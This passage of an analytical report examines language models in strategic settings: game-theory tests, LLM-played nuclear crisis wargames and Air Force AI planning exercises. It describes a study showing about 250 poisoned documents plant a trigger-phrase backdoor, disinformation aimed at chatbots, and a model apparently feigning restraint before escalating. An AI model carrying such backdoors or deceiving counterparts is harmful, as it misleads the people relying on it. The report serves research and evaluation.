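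GPT-4 also seemed unforgiving in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. When a partner betrayed it in the first round and cooperated in the remaining nine, GPT-4 never cooperated again. In this version, betraying a cooperative partner earned 10 points a round and cooperating earned 8, so GPT-4 earned 90 points in those nine rounds instead of 72. Its behavior is a flaw only if the user values a good relationship over the highest score.

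Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?*, tested GPT-4 and other models using regret, the measure behind the Hedge guarantee. The losses from each action changed over time, sometimes gradually and sometimes arbitrarily, and the models saw the losses from every action, including those they hadn't chosen. In most cases regret grew more slowly than the number of rounds, as it does for algorithms with a proven guarantee. Park and colleagues' partial explanation is that if the training text records people who mostly choose what has worked best so far, with some random variation, a model that imitates them will resemble a known no-regret algorithm. But they also found simple sequences on which GPT-4's regret did not grow more slowly than the number of rounds. Training designed to reduce regret helped with those cases.

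A player can have low regret and still play poorly, as in the convoy example. In the football game, GPT-4 earned 50 points by always choosing football. No other fixed choice would have earned more, so its regret was zero, but it missed out on 35 points by ignoring an obvious pattern.

### Tournaments with a changing population

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in which language models made about 32,000 decisions, each with a written explanation. Most tournaments began with 24 players, consisting of ten simple programs and two language models with two copies of each. Players earned 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both betrayed. If only one betrayed, that player earned 5 and the other got nothing. After each of the first four phases, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones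 lost them.

The main variable was the chance that a match would end after each round. When that chance is 10 percent, a player facing a partner who never forgives can expect about 29 points from always cooperating and about 14 from always betraying. When it is 75 percent, the player can expect about 5.3 points from betraying and 4 from cooperating. If matches have no length limit, the best choice against such a partner switches from cooperation to betrayal when the chance rises above 50 percent.

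| Chance of ending each round | Gemini cooperated | OpenAI model cooperated | Final copies: Gemini | Final copies: OpenAI model | Final copies: Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The models in these rows were Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini. Gemini changed its play sharply when the game was likely to end soon, while GPT-4o mini became more cooperative and disappeared. One of GPT-4o mini's explanations mentioned the 75 percent chance that the game would end, but the model still cooperated on the grounds that this might build trust.

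The Bayesian program is a useful comparison because it is simple. It considers four strategies the opponent might be using, updates the probability of each after every move, and plays the best reply to the most likely one. It did better than both language models in the long matches but died out in the shortest ones. In the final tournament, which included Claude 3 Haiku, it tied with Gemini for first place.

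These results are better evidence of adaptation to rules than to opponents. The prompt included the probability that the match would end, so the models did not have to discover it. The simple programs never changed their strategies, only the number of copies of each. In one tournament the researchers kept reintroducing a random player, and both models became more forgiving after a betrayal. Payne and Alloui-Cros interpret this as adaptation to a noisy environment. However, the models had no memory of earlier matches and could not know that the random player kept returning. They may have been more forgiving because the mix of opponents was different, or by chance, since the researchers ran each tournament only once.

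### Hidden information and shifting rules

Real opponents hide information. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 in Liar's Poker, a bluffing game in which players bid on how often a digit appears across all hands. Both models calculated probabilities for the digits they could not see and generally assumed nobody was bluffing. Their bids followed their own hands so closely that other players could learn about those hands from the bids. Their written reasoning showed no adjustment to the other players. All the models tested did worse than a program trained specifically for the game, but they improved when given advice by such a program.

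*SAGE* (2026) adds software that keeps explicit guesses about the type of opponent a language model faces. In a card game where players compete for prizes, a plain language model lost ground to a scripted opponent that always matched its card to the prize's value, while SAGE consistently exploited that opponent. For most types of game, SAGE settled on an accurate guess within fifteen games, but in Liar's Dice it misidentified two types of opponent. The difference between SAGE and the plain model suggests that some of the model's weakness comes from how people use it, and that ordinary code for tracking an opponent can make up for part of that weakness.

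More recent models still have trouble keeping track of what they cannot see. In *Age of LLM*, Ricci (2026) had 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, play 54 matches of a war game in which most enemy units are hidden. About 58 percent of illegal moves came from mistakes about hidden information, such as giving orders based on parts of the map the player could not see. The test's design may explain some of these mistakes, because each turn was a fresh call to the model, which received the current view, the results of its last turn and the diplomatic messages, but no notes on its earlier plans. The models also could not learn from one match to the next, so the test cannot show whether they improve against a familiar opponent.

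Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, used a game with no opponent and changed its rules during play. The models had to collect keys on a grid and reach a door, with a limited and sometimes inaccurate view. Every 25 steps, movement could become less reliable or more costly. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 22 to 50 percent of games, depending on the model and grid size. Qwen3, without step-by-step reasoning, succeeded in 2 percent at most. Some models committed too early to a theory of the hidden rules and failed to revise it after the rules changed. The main test combined all the difficulties, so its scores do not show how much the rule changes alone hurt performance. The ranking of the four better models varied with grid size, but chance may explain much of that variation, because each score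 is based on 50 games and has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

An organisation could try to learn from results which model to use, instead of choosing one in advance. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) tested a method like this, similar to expert weighting, with ten language models, five games and opponents that could adapt. A model's success depended heavily on the game and the opponent. The method, a simple algorithm, was more reliable across games than the alternatives but did worse than the best single model, as expected from the theory. The study needed many more repeated runs than ordinary benchmarks do to get a reliable signal.

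### Documents written to mislead a model

An opponent can also influence a model without playing against it, by publishing text that the model will read. The text may reach the model through a web search, or it may enter the training data, where its effect can last until the developer trains a new model.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that the number of harmful documents needed to attack a model stayed about the same as the model and its training data grew. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 harmful documents in the training data were enough to make every size of model produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The largest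 model had learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest but needed no more harmful documents, which made up about 0.00016 percent of its training data. Developers previously had reason to hope that larger training sets would protect them, because they assumed an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the data.

Within the tested range, a model's larger size did not protect it from planted documents. The experiment doesn't show that 250 documents could make a model give subtly bad military advice. Gibberish is a simple behaviour and easy to notice, and the largest current models are far bigger than those tested. Developers also filter their data and train models further after pretraining. Still, ordinary tests would not reveal a hidden reaction to a rare phrase, because the model behaves normally until someone uses the phrase.

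The best-known case outside the laboratory is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. By one estimate it published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites had few human readers, which led some researchers to suspect that the articles were meant for AI systems. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false story in about 33 percent of responses, corrected it in 48 percent and gave no useful answer in the rest.

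Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) disputed this account in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They tested four chatbots and found that only 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references clustered on narrow questions that reliable outlets had hardly covered. Alyukov and colleagues attributed this to a "data void", a lack of other sources, rather than to successful manipulation of the models.

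NewsGuard's figure does not estimate how often ordinary users see false claims, because NewsGuard chose stories that the network was already spreading, and some of its questions imitated a user who wanted to produce propaganda. The other study's lower figure is probably closer to that rate, though it also depends on the choice of questions. Neither study can establish what the network's operators intended. The explanations are also compatible, since someone who publishes millions of articles will fill many gaps, whether on purpose or not.

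The disagreement matters more for the remedy. If the main problem is a lack of other sources, blocking one network will help only until another site fills the gap, and a model needs to detect when it has found no reliable source. Such gaps are likely to be common in decision support. In the first hours of a border clash in a remote district, the only detailed accounts may come from one of the sides, so an opponent's documents would have no good articles to outweigh.

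### Laboratory opponents and real ones

A successful laboratory attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one proves much less, because a better opponent may succeed, as the later attacks on KataGo did. It therefore matters how hard the opponent tried. In *AdvPlan-Bench*, Kapanova, Kanhai and colleagues (2026) varied the opponent's effort in 150 invented planning scenarios. One side's plan stayed fixed while the other side generated between 1 and 16 replies and used the best. The first side's score, where 0.5 means equality, fell from 0.518 with one reply to 0.480 with 16.

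That fall is less informative than it looks, because the score is based on the difference between two quality ratings, and each plan is rated without regard to the other. The first side's advantage falls simply because the best of 16 plans usually has a higher rating than a single plan. The benchmark used no live language model, and Kapanova and colleagues state that it provides no evidence about real decisions. A better test would rate each reply by how much it damages the plan it answers.

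Opponents that learn also make it harder to measure whether a strategy has improved. *Evolving in the Agent Jungle via History-Informed Opponent Awareness* (2026) points out that a better strategy can appear to fail because the opponents improved at the same time. A worse strategy can appear to succeed because it exploits an opponent's temporary habit. Testing against both old and new opponents helps to separate these cases. A model that adjusts to an opponent's behaviour also gives the opponent a way to steer it. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), researchers trained language-model agents to influence how other agents learned. In competitive games the trained agents exploited the others, and in cooperative games they guided them towards outcomes that benefited both.

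Real opponents usually have less access to the system they are attacking than opponents in experiments do. The Go attackers practised against an exact copy of a program that did not change, and they learned the result of every game. An enemy might buy the same commercial language model as an army uses, but would lack the instructions, documents and software the army uses with it. It would rarely see the model's recommendation, and could not easily tell whether a commander had followed it. Each attempt might also lead to deaths or reveal the method. The win rates in Go are therefore a poor estimate of how often an attack on a model advising an army would succeed.

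But real opponents have options that games leave out. They can steal the missing documents, bribe someone who has seen the recommendations, or save a deception for the most important decision. The experiments also don't show how quickly a human enemy would notice and exploit a pattern in a model's advice, and whether the convoy should keep to the safer road depends on that speed. Wang and colleagues report that their main Go attack took the equivalent of about 2,200 days of computing on a single graphics processor, but nobody can convert that figure into the time an enemy would need in a military campaign.

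## Simulated crises and wargames played by language models

People in a real crisis can bluff, threaten and negotiate, unlike players in a game where the only choice is between football and ballet. Armed forces have long studied crises with wargames, in which people play leaders or commanders in an invented conflict. Researchers now also have language models play, partly because they can rerun the same crisis many times while changing one detail.

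### The first studies

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put copies of one model in charge of eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Every day, each copy chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack, and a separate model described the consequences. The researchers scored each action by severity, giving −2 to a conciliatory step, 12 to non-violent escalation, 28 to violence and 60 to a nuclear strike.

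Each of five models played each of three scenarios ten times. In the scenario that began without any attack, GPT-3.5's average daily score rose from about 10 to 26. Every model's average score ended higher than it began in every scenario, though most of these increases were small enough to be due to chance. Scores also jumped without warning, sometimes by more than half in a single day.

The finished chatbots rarely chose nuclear strikes. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never did, and strikes made up about 0.2 percent or less of the actions GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 took. For a version of GPT-4 that had only been pretrained, the figure was about 7 percent. It once justified a strike by writing, "We have it! Let's use it." Later training therefore seems to greatly affect how a model behaves in a crisis, although the pretrained version was also worse at following instructions in general.

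Rivera and colleagues had no human players for comparison. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams and played a two-move crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o played the same crisis separately, each writing the discussion of a whole team. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The newer models were less like the experts, with GPT-4 matching them on 10 actions and GPT-4o on 9.

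Even when the experts' first move was conciliatory, their second was aggressive 65 percent of the time, compared with 73 to 86 percent for the models. A bigger difference was that the simulated players hardly ever disagreed in their discussions. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change what a team did, so these models would have been useless for predicting how a particular leader would react. Instructions could also backfire. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when it was given the president's priorities, which were to protect American lives, then the ships, and then to avoid escalation.

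All the models in both studies are long superseded, so their scores say little about current systems.

### Payne's nuclear crisis tournament

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) tested newer models in a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two invented nuclear powers. One had better technology and more warheads, and the other had a much larger army. Payne is a professor of strategy at King's College London and co-author of the Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in the previous section.

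On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and forecast the opponent's next move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions had values from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population, but the models saw only descriptions of the actions, not their values. The side with the higher-valued action generally gained territory, and a lead of five points won the game. Actions at nuclear levels also carried a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident, which replaced the chosen action with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side that had the accident knew about it.

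The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns. Each pair of models played six times, and each model played itself once. Nine games had no deadline except a 40-turn limit. The other twelve had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, when the side with more territory would win, but in half of them one side won outright well before the deadline. The win rates in the table exclude the three self-play games, while the forecast errors include them.

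| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Won overall | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) | 67% | 85 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 50% | 97 points |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 33% | 149 points |

Against Claude, GPT-5.2 lost all three open-ended games and won all three deadline games. Three wins spread at random over six games would all land in the deadline games one time in 20, so the results alone are only moderate evidence of a real change. GPT-5.2's moves are better evidence. They averaged 78 points without a deadline, close to the value of a full-scale conventional assault, and 200 with one, above the value of deploying nuclear weapons near the front.

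The forecast errors are hard to interpret because the steps on the scale are uneven. Every conventional action, from a diplomatic protest to all-out war, lies between 3 and 100, so an error of 85 points could mean mistaking one for the other. Higher on the scale, a single step can be 125 points. Averages also obscure the worst mistakes. The opponent's action was at least 200 points higher than forecast in 6 percent of Claude's forecasts, 8 percent of Gemini's and 11 percent of GPT-5.2's.

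Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. The rules at least partly explain the lack of concessions, because a side that conceded while its opponent did not would lose territory. *Trigger-Happy AI?*, a blog post drafted with AI help, makes the same objection and adds that the game gave no points for making peace. The models were still capable of restraint. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons.

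### Nuclear threats and nuclear use

Press accounts often did not distinguish between threatening to use nuclear weapons and using them. The two are easy to confuse because the paper's figures for them are similar. At least one side signalled in every game, for example by moving nuclear weapons forward, and both sides did so in 95 percent of games. Payne also reports tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes on military targets, in 95 percent of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the signalling figure in its headline and the tactical use figure in a quotation from Payne. The headline of Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* mentions only strikes.

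The count of nuclear use is slightly too broad because it includes every action worth 450 points or more. Two of those actions are threats, one of which is to target major cities unless the enemy surrenders. Payne mentions three occasions when a player made a threat of this kind before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. The number of games with actual use may therefore be slightly lower than 20 of 21, though it was clearly high.

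Payne (2026) makes a similar slip in *Shall we play a game?*, a short essay about the study, when discussing the finding that nuclear weapons rarely made opponents back down. Payne writes that opponents de-escalated 25 percent of the time after tactical nuclear use, but in the paper that figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including signals. For actions worth 450 points or more, the de-escalation rate was 18 percent in the main text and 14 percent (4 of 28 cases) in an appendix.

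Full-scale nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 never deliberately chose it, but in the other two cases it chose a lower action and the accident rule raised that action to the maximum. One forum post was titled *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* because of these results, but three cases are too few to support a ratio.

### A forecast that failed on turn 19

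One game between GPT-5.2 and Gemini was due to end after turn 20, and both sides were told at the start that defeat would destroy their government. GPT-5.2 had been fairly restrained for 18 turns and was behind on territory.

| Turn | GPT-5.2's signal | GPT-5.2's action |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | Deploy nuclear weapons forward (175) | The same (175) |
| 18 | Threaten a nuclear strike (350) | Conventional assault (80) |
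| 19 | Several tactical nuclear strikes (725) | The same (725), raised by accident to full nuclear war (1,000) |

Before turn 19, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2 had consistently announced more than it carried out. Gemini forecast all-out conventional war, worth 100 points. The forecast would have been 625 points too low even without the accident. According to the paper's description of the rules, Gemini received GPT-5.2's signal for turn 19 only after the turn was over, so this accurate warning came too late to help.

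GPT-5.2 wrote that it was losing on the only measure that decided the game and had almost no time left. Gemini also had information about the deadline and the territory, so missing information does not explain its mistake. It relied on a pattern that held only while GPT-5.2 still had time to wait. This is concept shift, as described in the first section, because the same record of restraint now preceded a different action. Ten more turns of restraint would have made Gemini's forecast more confident but no better. Lucas made the same point about economic policy, arguing that people's past behaviour is a poor guide once their incentives have changed. A better forecast would have started from what GPT-5.2 could still gain by holding back with one turn left.

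Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built up its reputation on purpose. Gemini would have lost just as thoroughly whether GPT-5.2 had planned to deceive it or had sincerely changed its behaviour.

Claude made a similar mistake in a 12-turn game. On turn 11 it led by almost four points, with a five-point lead needed to win outright. It wrote that desperation might overcome GPT-5.2's reluctance to use nuclear weapons, but forecast only a nuclear test. GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might be hiding a real attack, then forecast another threat just before the attack came. These games show that a model can describe a danger correctly and still give it too little weight in its forecast. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because Payne picked them for how badly the forecasts failed.

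### Objections to the tournament

Payne accepts that 21 games are too few for firm statistics. The effect of deadlines is also hard to isolate because the games with deadlines had different stories from those without. In one, players read that survival required "decisive nuclear action", and in the scenario from the turn-19 example they read that "all options must be considered". These words might have led GPT-5.2 to escalate even without a deadline.

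Payne replies that each model behaved in a recognisable way across scenarios, which suggests that the deadline was the cause. The best evidence for this is a contest over mining rights, whose prompt included a deadline but no threat to national survival. GPT-5.2 won both its games in that scenario and reached the level of nuclear use in each. But the prompt also described the contest as winner-takes-all. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would be a clean test and would require few resources.

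Another objection is that the Cold War setting led the models to act out familiar stories. Payne answers that the models behaved very differently with the same country profiles, and that each model played both countries. This is a good reply to the claim that the setting determined their behavior, but the setting could still have made all three more aggressive.

Payne's games also had no human players. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) argues that games between models provide evidence about models and almost none about how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. Payne largely agrees, and describes the subject as "machine psychology". But Payne also calls the rates of nuclear use remarkably high by historical standards, and history is a poor control for an invented game. Human players might also have used nuclear weapons often under these rules, since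 nobody would really die and holding back could lose the game.

Panda and Reddie suggest that the escalation comes from the models' training data. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it. Officials discuss their doubts in private, so those doubts do not appear in the training data. This explanation is plausible, and Rivera and colleagues had proposed something similar, but nobody has tested it by training otherwise identical models on different texts.

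### Benchmarks with more scenarios

Larger tests cover many more decisions but leave out the back-and-forth of a long game. The Critical Foreign Policy Decisions benchmark, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), tested models' recommendations in diplomatic and military scenarios. The recommendations differed widely between models and depended on which country the model was advising.

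CSIS and the company Scale AI then built a test about nuclear policy, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and gave each prompt to each of eight models five times. About half the scenarios were crises in which a nuclear-armed country could do nothing, threaten force or use force, either conventional or nuclear. The models chose a nuclear option in between 8 percent (ERNIE 4.5) and 23 percent (GLM-4.7) of answers, and nearly all of these choices were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent of answers, but it was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

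These rates are far lower than Payne's partly because they count individual choices, while Payne counted whole games. An average game in the tournament involved about 31 choices. If each had an independent 1.9 percent chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45 percent of games would contain at least one. That is still far below Payne's rate, and the higher stakes and the scoring in Payne's game may explain the difference.

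The benchmark's most useful finding for decision support is that answers to the same crisis prompt often differed when only the order of the options changed. All five answers to a prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time. For a third of the prompts, the most common answer came up no more than three times in five. A leader who asks once would not know whether asking again would bring different advice.

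Changes to the question also affected the models' choices. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and three chose them more often when the question included sentences that stressed a threat to national survival and raised the possibility of a nuclear strike. Jensen and colleagues point out that different advice for different countries may be appropriate, and their test has no correct answers to check the advice against. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) reports a difference that is harder to defend: some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

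Newer models also respond strongly to framing. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) used a dispute between allies over Greenland to test eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them with coercion. However, the study counted economic pressure and harsher language as escalation, and some of that may be a sensible response to a bullying ally.

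Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested battlefield decisions instead of diplomacy. They based 136 scenarios on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. They scored nine models from 0 to 1 on their choice of targets, forces and timing and on how well they protected their own troops. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average of 0.84. Removing 40 percent of the information lowered its score to 0.74, and removing 60 percent lowered it to 0.52. Replacing 40 percent with contradictory reports did more damage, lowering the score to 0.48. Models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the contradiction, which is a serious weakness if an enemy is supplying some of the reports.

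The benchmark probably exaggerates how badly the models performed. Its scoring has no category for asking for more information or for pointing out that two reports conflict. It also has no human comparison, although officers would do worse too with most of their briefing missing. The three language models that graded the answers were also among the nine tested. *WARBENCH* reports that, in a check of 27 scenarios, experts' checklists kept the grading close to human judgment on legal questions.

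The same benchmark measured how often the models complied with the laws of war in scenarios that tested their compliance. Claude Opus 4.6 complied 92 percent of the time, while three small models that can run on a laptop complied only 31 to 39 percent. Step-by-step reasoning raised compliance by an average of about four percentage points in the five models that supported it, but barely improved their tactics.

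### From simulated leaders to real advisers

Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne as saying that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that strategists already use chatbots as advisers. The models in Payne's tournament had to act alone, whereas a leader advised by a chatbot can reject its recommendation or ask for others. Rivera and colleagues warn that people may come to follow such advice with little thought, which would reduce this difference.

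The simulations can't establish how often a model would give dangerous advice in a real crisis, because the rates depend so heavily on the rules and the wording. Sensitivity to wording also matters in real use, and any organisation can test its own system for it by asking the same question several times, then adding a deadline or changing the name of the country. Advice that changes for no good reason deserves little trust, but consistent advice may still be wrong. Gemini, for example, might well have forecast restraint on turn 19 however many times anyone asked.

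Panda and Reddie would rather use models to support human players, for example by helping them think through what an adversary might do. The failed forecasts give this idea some support. Claude and Gemini each described the danger before forecasting a milder outcome, so a leader who read their reasoning might have been better prepared than one who saw only the forecast. Testing this would require giving a model's advice to some teams of human players and not to others, which none of these studies did.

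## Military exercises comparing AI-written plans with staff plans

The US Air Force has come closer to such a test with DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of exercises held in Las Vegas since April 2025 in which military crews solve planning problems with and without AI tools. In the best-known round, 97 percent of the best tool's plans were sound, compared with 48 percent of the crews' own. To interpret these figures, readers need to know what the crews had to write and how it was graded.

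### What a course of action contains

A course of action is a plan option that specifies which forces do what, where and when. A staff normally writes several so the commander has a real choice. The U.S. Army's *Risk-Decision Methodology* advises planners to list different ways of countering each risk and to build options from them. Against enemy air defences, for example, one option might use artillery to suppress them, and another might use deception to divert the enemy's attention.

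Under Sri Lanka Navy doctrine, which resembles American doctrine on this point, the staff then checks whether each option is suitable (it would achieve the mission), feasible (the forces, fuel and time exist), acceptable (the result justifies the losses and resources used), distinguishable from the other options, and complete. In a separate step, the staff takes the options that pass and wargames each one against several possible enemy actions.

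The DASH exercises cover a narrower job called "battle management", the direction of forces during a fight. It accounts for 13 of the 52 kinds of decision into which the Air Force divides command. DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces* (2025) describes how these decisions follow one another. One is whether an object should become a target, the next is which weapon is best, and another is how to build the rest of the operation around that choice. For a bomber, this means finding a route and arranging refuelling, surveillance and protection from air defences.

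### DASH-1 and DASH-2

In the first round, American and Canadian personnel worked through a combat scenario in the usual way, then a similar one with AI tools. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, the Air Force reported decisions seven times as fast and three times as many valid solutions, with machine errors "on par with human error". Some of the gain may have come from practice, because the crew worked without the tools first. Having half the crews start with the tools would separate the effect of practice from the effect of the tools.

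DASH-2, held in July 2025, covered only the choice of weapons for targets. The Pentagon published its account in *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (Department of War, 2025). Days later, Major General Robert Claude gave reporters a more cautious account, which appears in *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (Breaking Defense, 2025).

| | Press release | General Claude |
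|---|---|---|
| Time the tools took | Under 10 seconds | About 8 seconds |
| Time people took | Not given | About 16 minutes |
| Number of options | 30 times as many as people | 10, against 3 from people |
| Quality | Accuracy on par with people | Not all options were viable |

These accounts can both be true, because if the crews also made many mistakes, the software could match their accuracy and still produce plans that would not work. The release omits the crews' error rate, so readers cannot tell whether "on par" means good or bad. It gives only one figure for quality: a single correction would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

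Equal accuracy is also less reassuring when a tool produces many more options than a crew does. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. If both were 70 percent accurate, a tool that wrote 300 options would produce 90 invalid ones, while a crew that wrote three would produce about one. The tools ranked their options, so a commander would mostly need the first few to be valid. The Air Force has not published how often the top-ranked options were valid.

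The speed figures vary too. The general's numbers imply that the tools were 120 times as fast as staff per batch, or 400 times as fast per option. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the exercises, put the gain at sixteen-fold in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Ohlund did not explain his lower figure, which may include the time people spent using the software.

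The errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general said a tool might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor without considering that the weather was cloudy. Reviewers are less likely to notice such a mistake than an absurd one. The general blamed the errors on developers having only two weeks to write the software. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025), the commander of the host unit attributed some wrong answers in the series to the Air Force not supplying any weather data. A human planner would think of the weather anyway. The missing data resembles the problem of missing variables that Lin and colleagues studied, and better software alone would not solve it.

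### The 97 percent result

DASH-3, in September 2025, required fuller courses of action. Six companies and a team from the host unit built tools, and personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain took part. The problems ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account, that the tools produced options in under a minute, while people typically took about 19 minutes.

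The 97 percent figure is the best tool's score, so it somewhat overstates how well the tools perform in general. If all seven tools were 90 percent reliable and judges marked 30 options from each, chance alone would raise the best score to about 97 percent on average. Chance would not explain the gap between 97 and 48 percent, but the conditions of the exercise might explain much of it.

Ohlund described those conditions in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the crews' normal training and gave the crews one hour under stress. Most participants knew air operations, but the problems also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The crews also had to use unclassified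 stand-ins for the networks and data they knew.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, including tables of how well each missile and jammer worked. The people were overloaded and forgot or misremembered parts of it. The company with the 97 percent tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form its software could use. The software therefore had an advantage in the comparison.

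This result is still useful because crews in a real war may also be rushed and face unfamiliar problems. It is also some evidence that AI tools don't always fail in new situations. But the briefing contained the new information, and that information was correct and complete enough to solve the problem. An enemy would try to prevent that. The result is also weak evidence about how experienced crews would do in their usual jobs.

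Ohlund added that none of the tools was ready for operational use and that writing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan. If each step independently had a 97 percent chance of being done correctly and nobody corrected mistakes, about 67 percent of plans would be free of error. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, who took part, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that gave the crew a good starting point.

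### The 2026 rounds

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several tools in an exercise called MASH. One tool recommended what to do about a target, a second matched weapons to that action, and a third added the supporting forces. Different companies built the tools for each step, and software from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, whose team finished five or six tasks with the tool in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. A week's practice may again account for part of the improvement. Henley reports a marked rise in the volume and quality of courses of action during the second week but does not say what share were viable. Ohlund told DefenseScoop in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026) that analysis of the data was still under way.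 Viability rates matter even more for a chain of tools than for a single tool, because a mistake about the target carries through to the weapon and the supporting forces.

The next round took place in July, according to Henley's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*, which the U.S. Air Force published in September 2026. Organisers changed the rules of engagement, which govern when forces may fire, while the scenario was running. Ohlund said the round focused on game theory and problems with no perfect answer. Henley gives no figures for how well people or tools coped with the changes.

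### What the Air Force has not published

The published results leave out several facts that would be needed to judge AI planning in general, and language models in particular.

- **Which tools used language models.** Ohlund said observers saw no hallucinations in DASH-3 and warned of the risk when tools use language models unfamiliar with military jargon. This suggests that some did, but the Air Force has not identified the companies or their methods. A program that produces thousands of ranked weapon choices in an hour could be ordinary optimisation software.
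- **Who judged viability, and by what rule.** The host unit analyses the results of DASH rounds, and it also entered its own team. That need not have biased the marking, but judges who did not know whether a person or a machine had written each plan would make the results more convincing. The Air Force has not said whether it did this.
- **How many problems DASH-3 included.** The figure of roughly 20 problems belongs to DASH-2. Without a number for DASH-3, nobody can calculate a margin of error for either 97 or 48 percent.
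- **Whether an opponent reacted to the plans.** An officer described the scenario in DASH-2 as a "generic red versus blue" contest, and Ohlund called it dynamic. Neither description establishes that the enemy side saw a plan begin and changed its own behaviour to defeat it.

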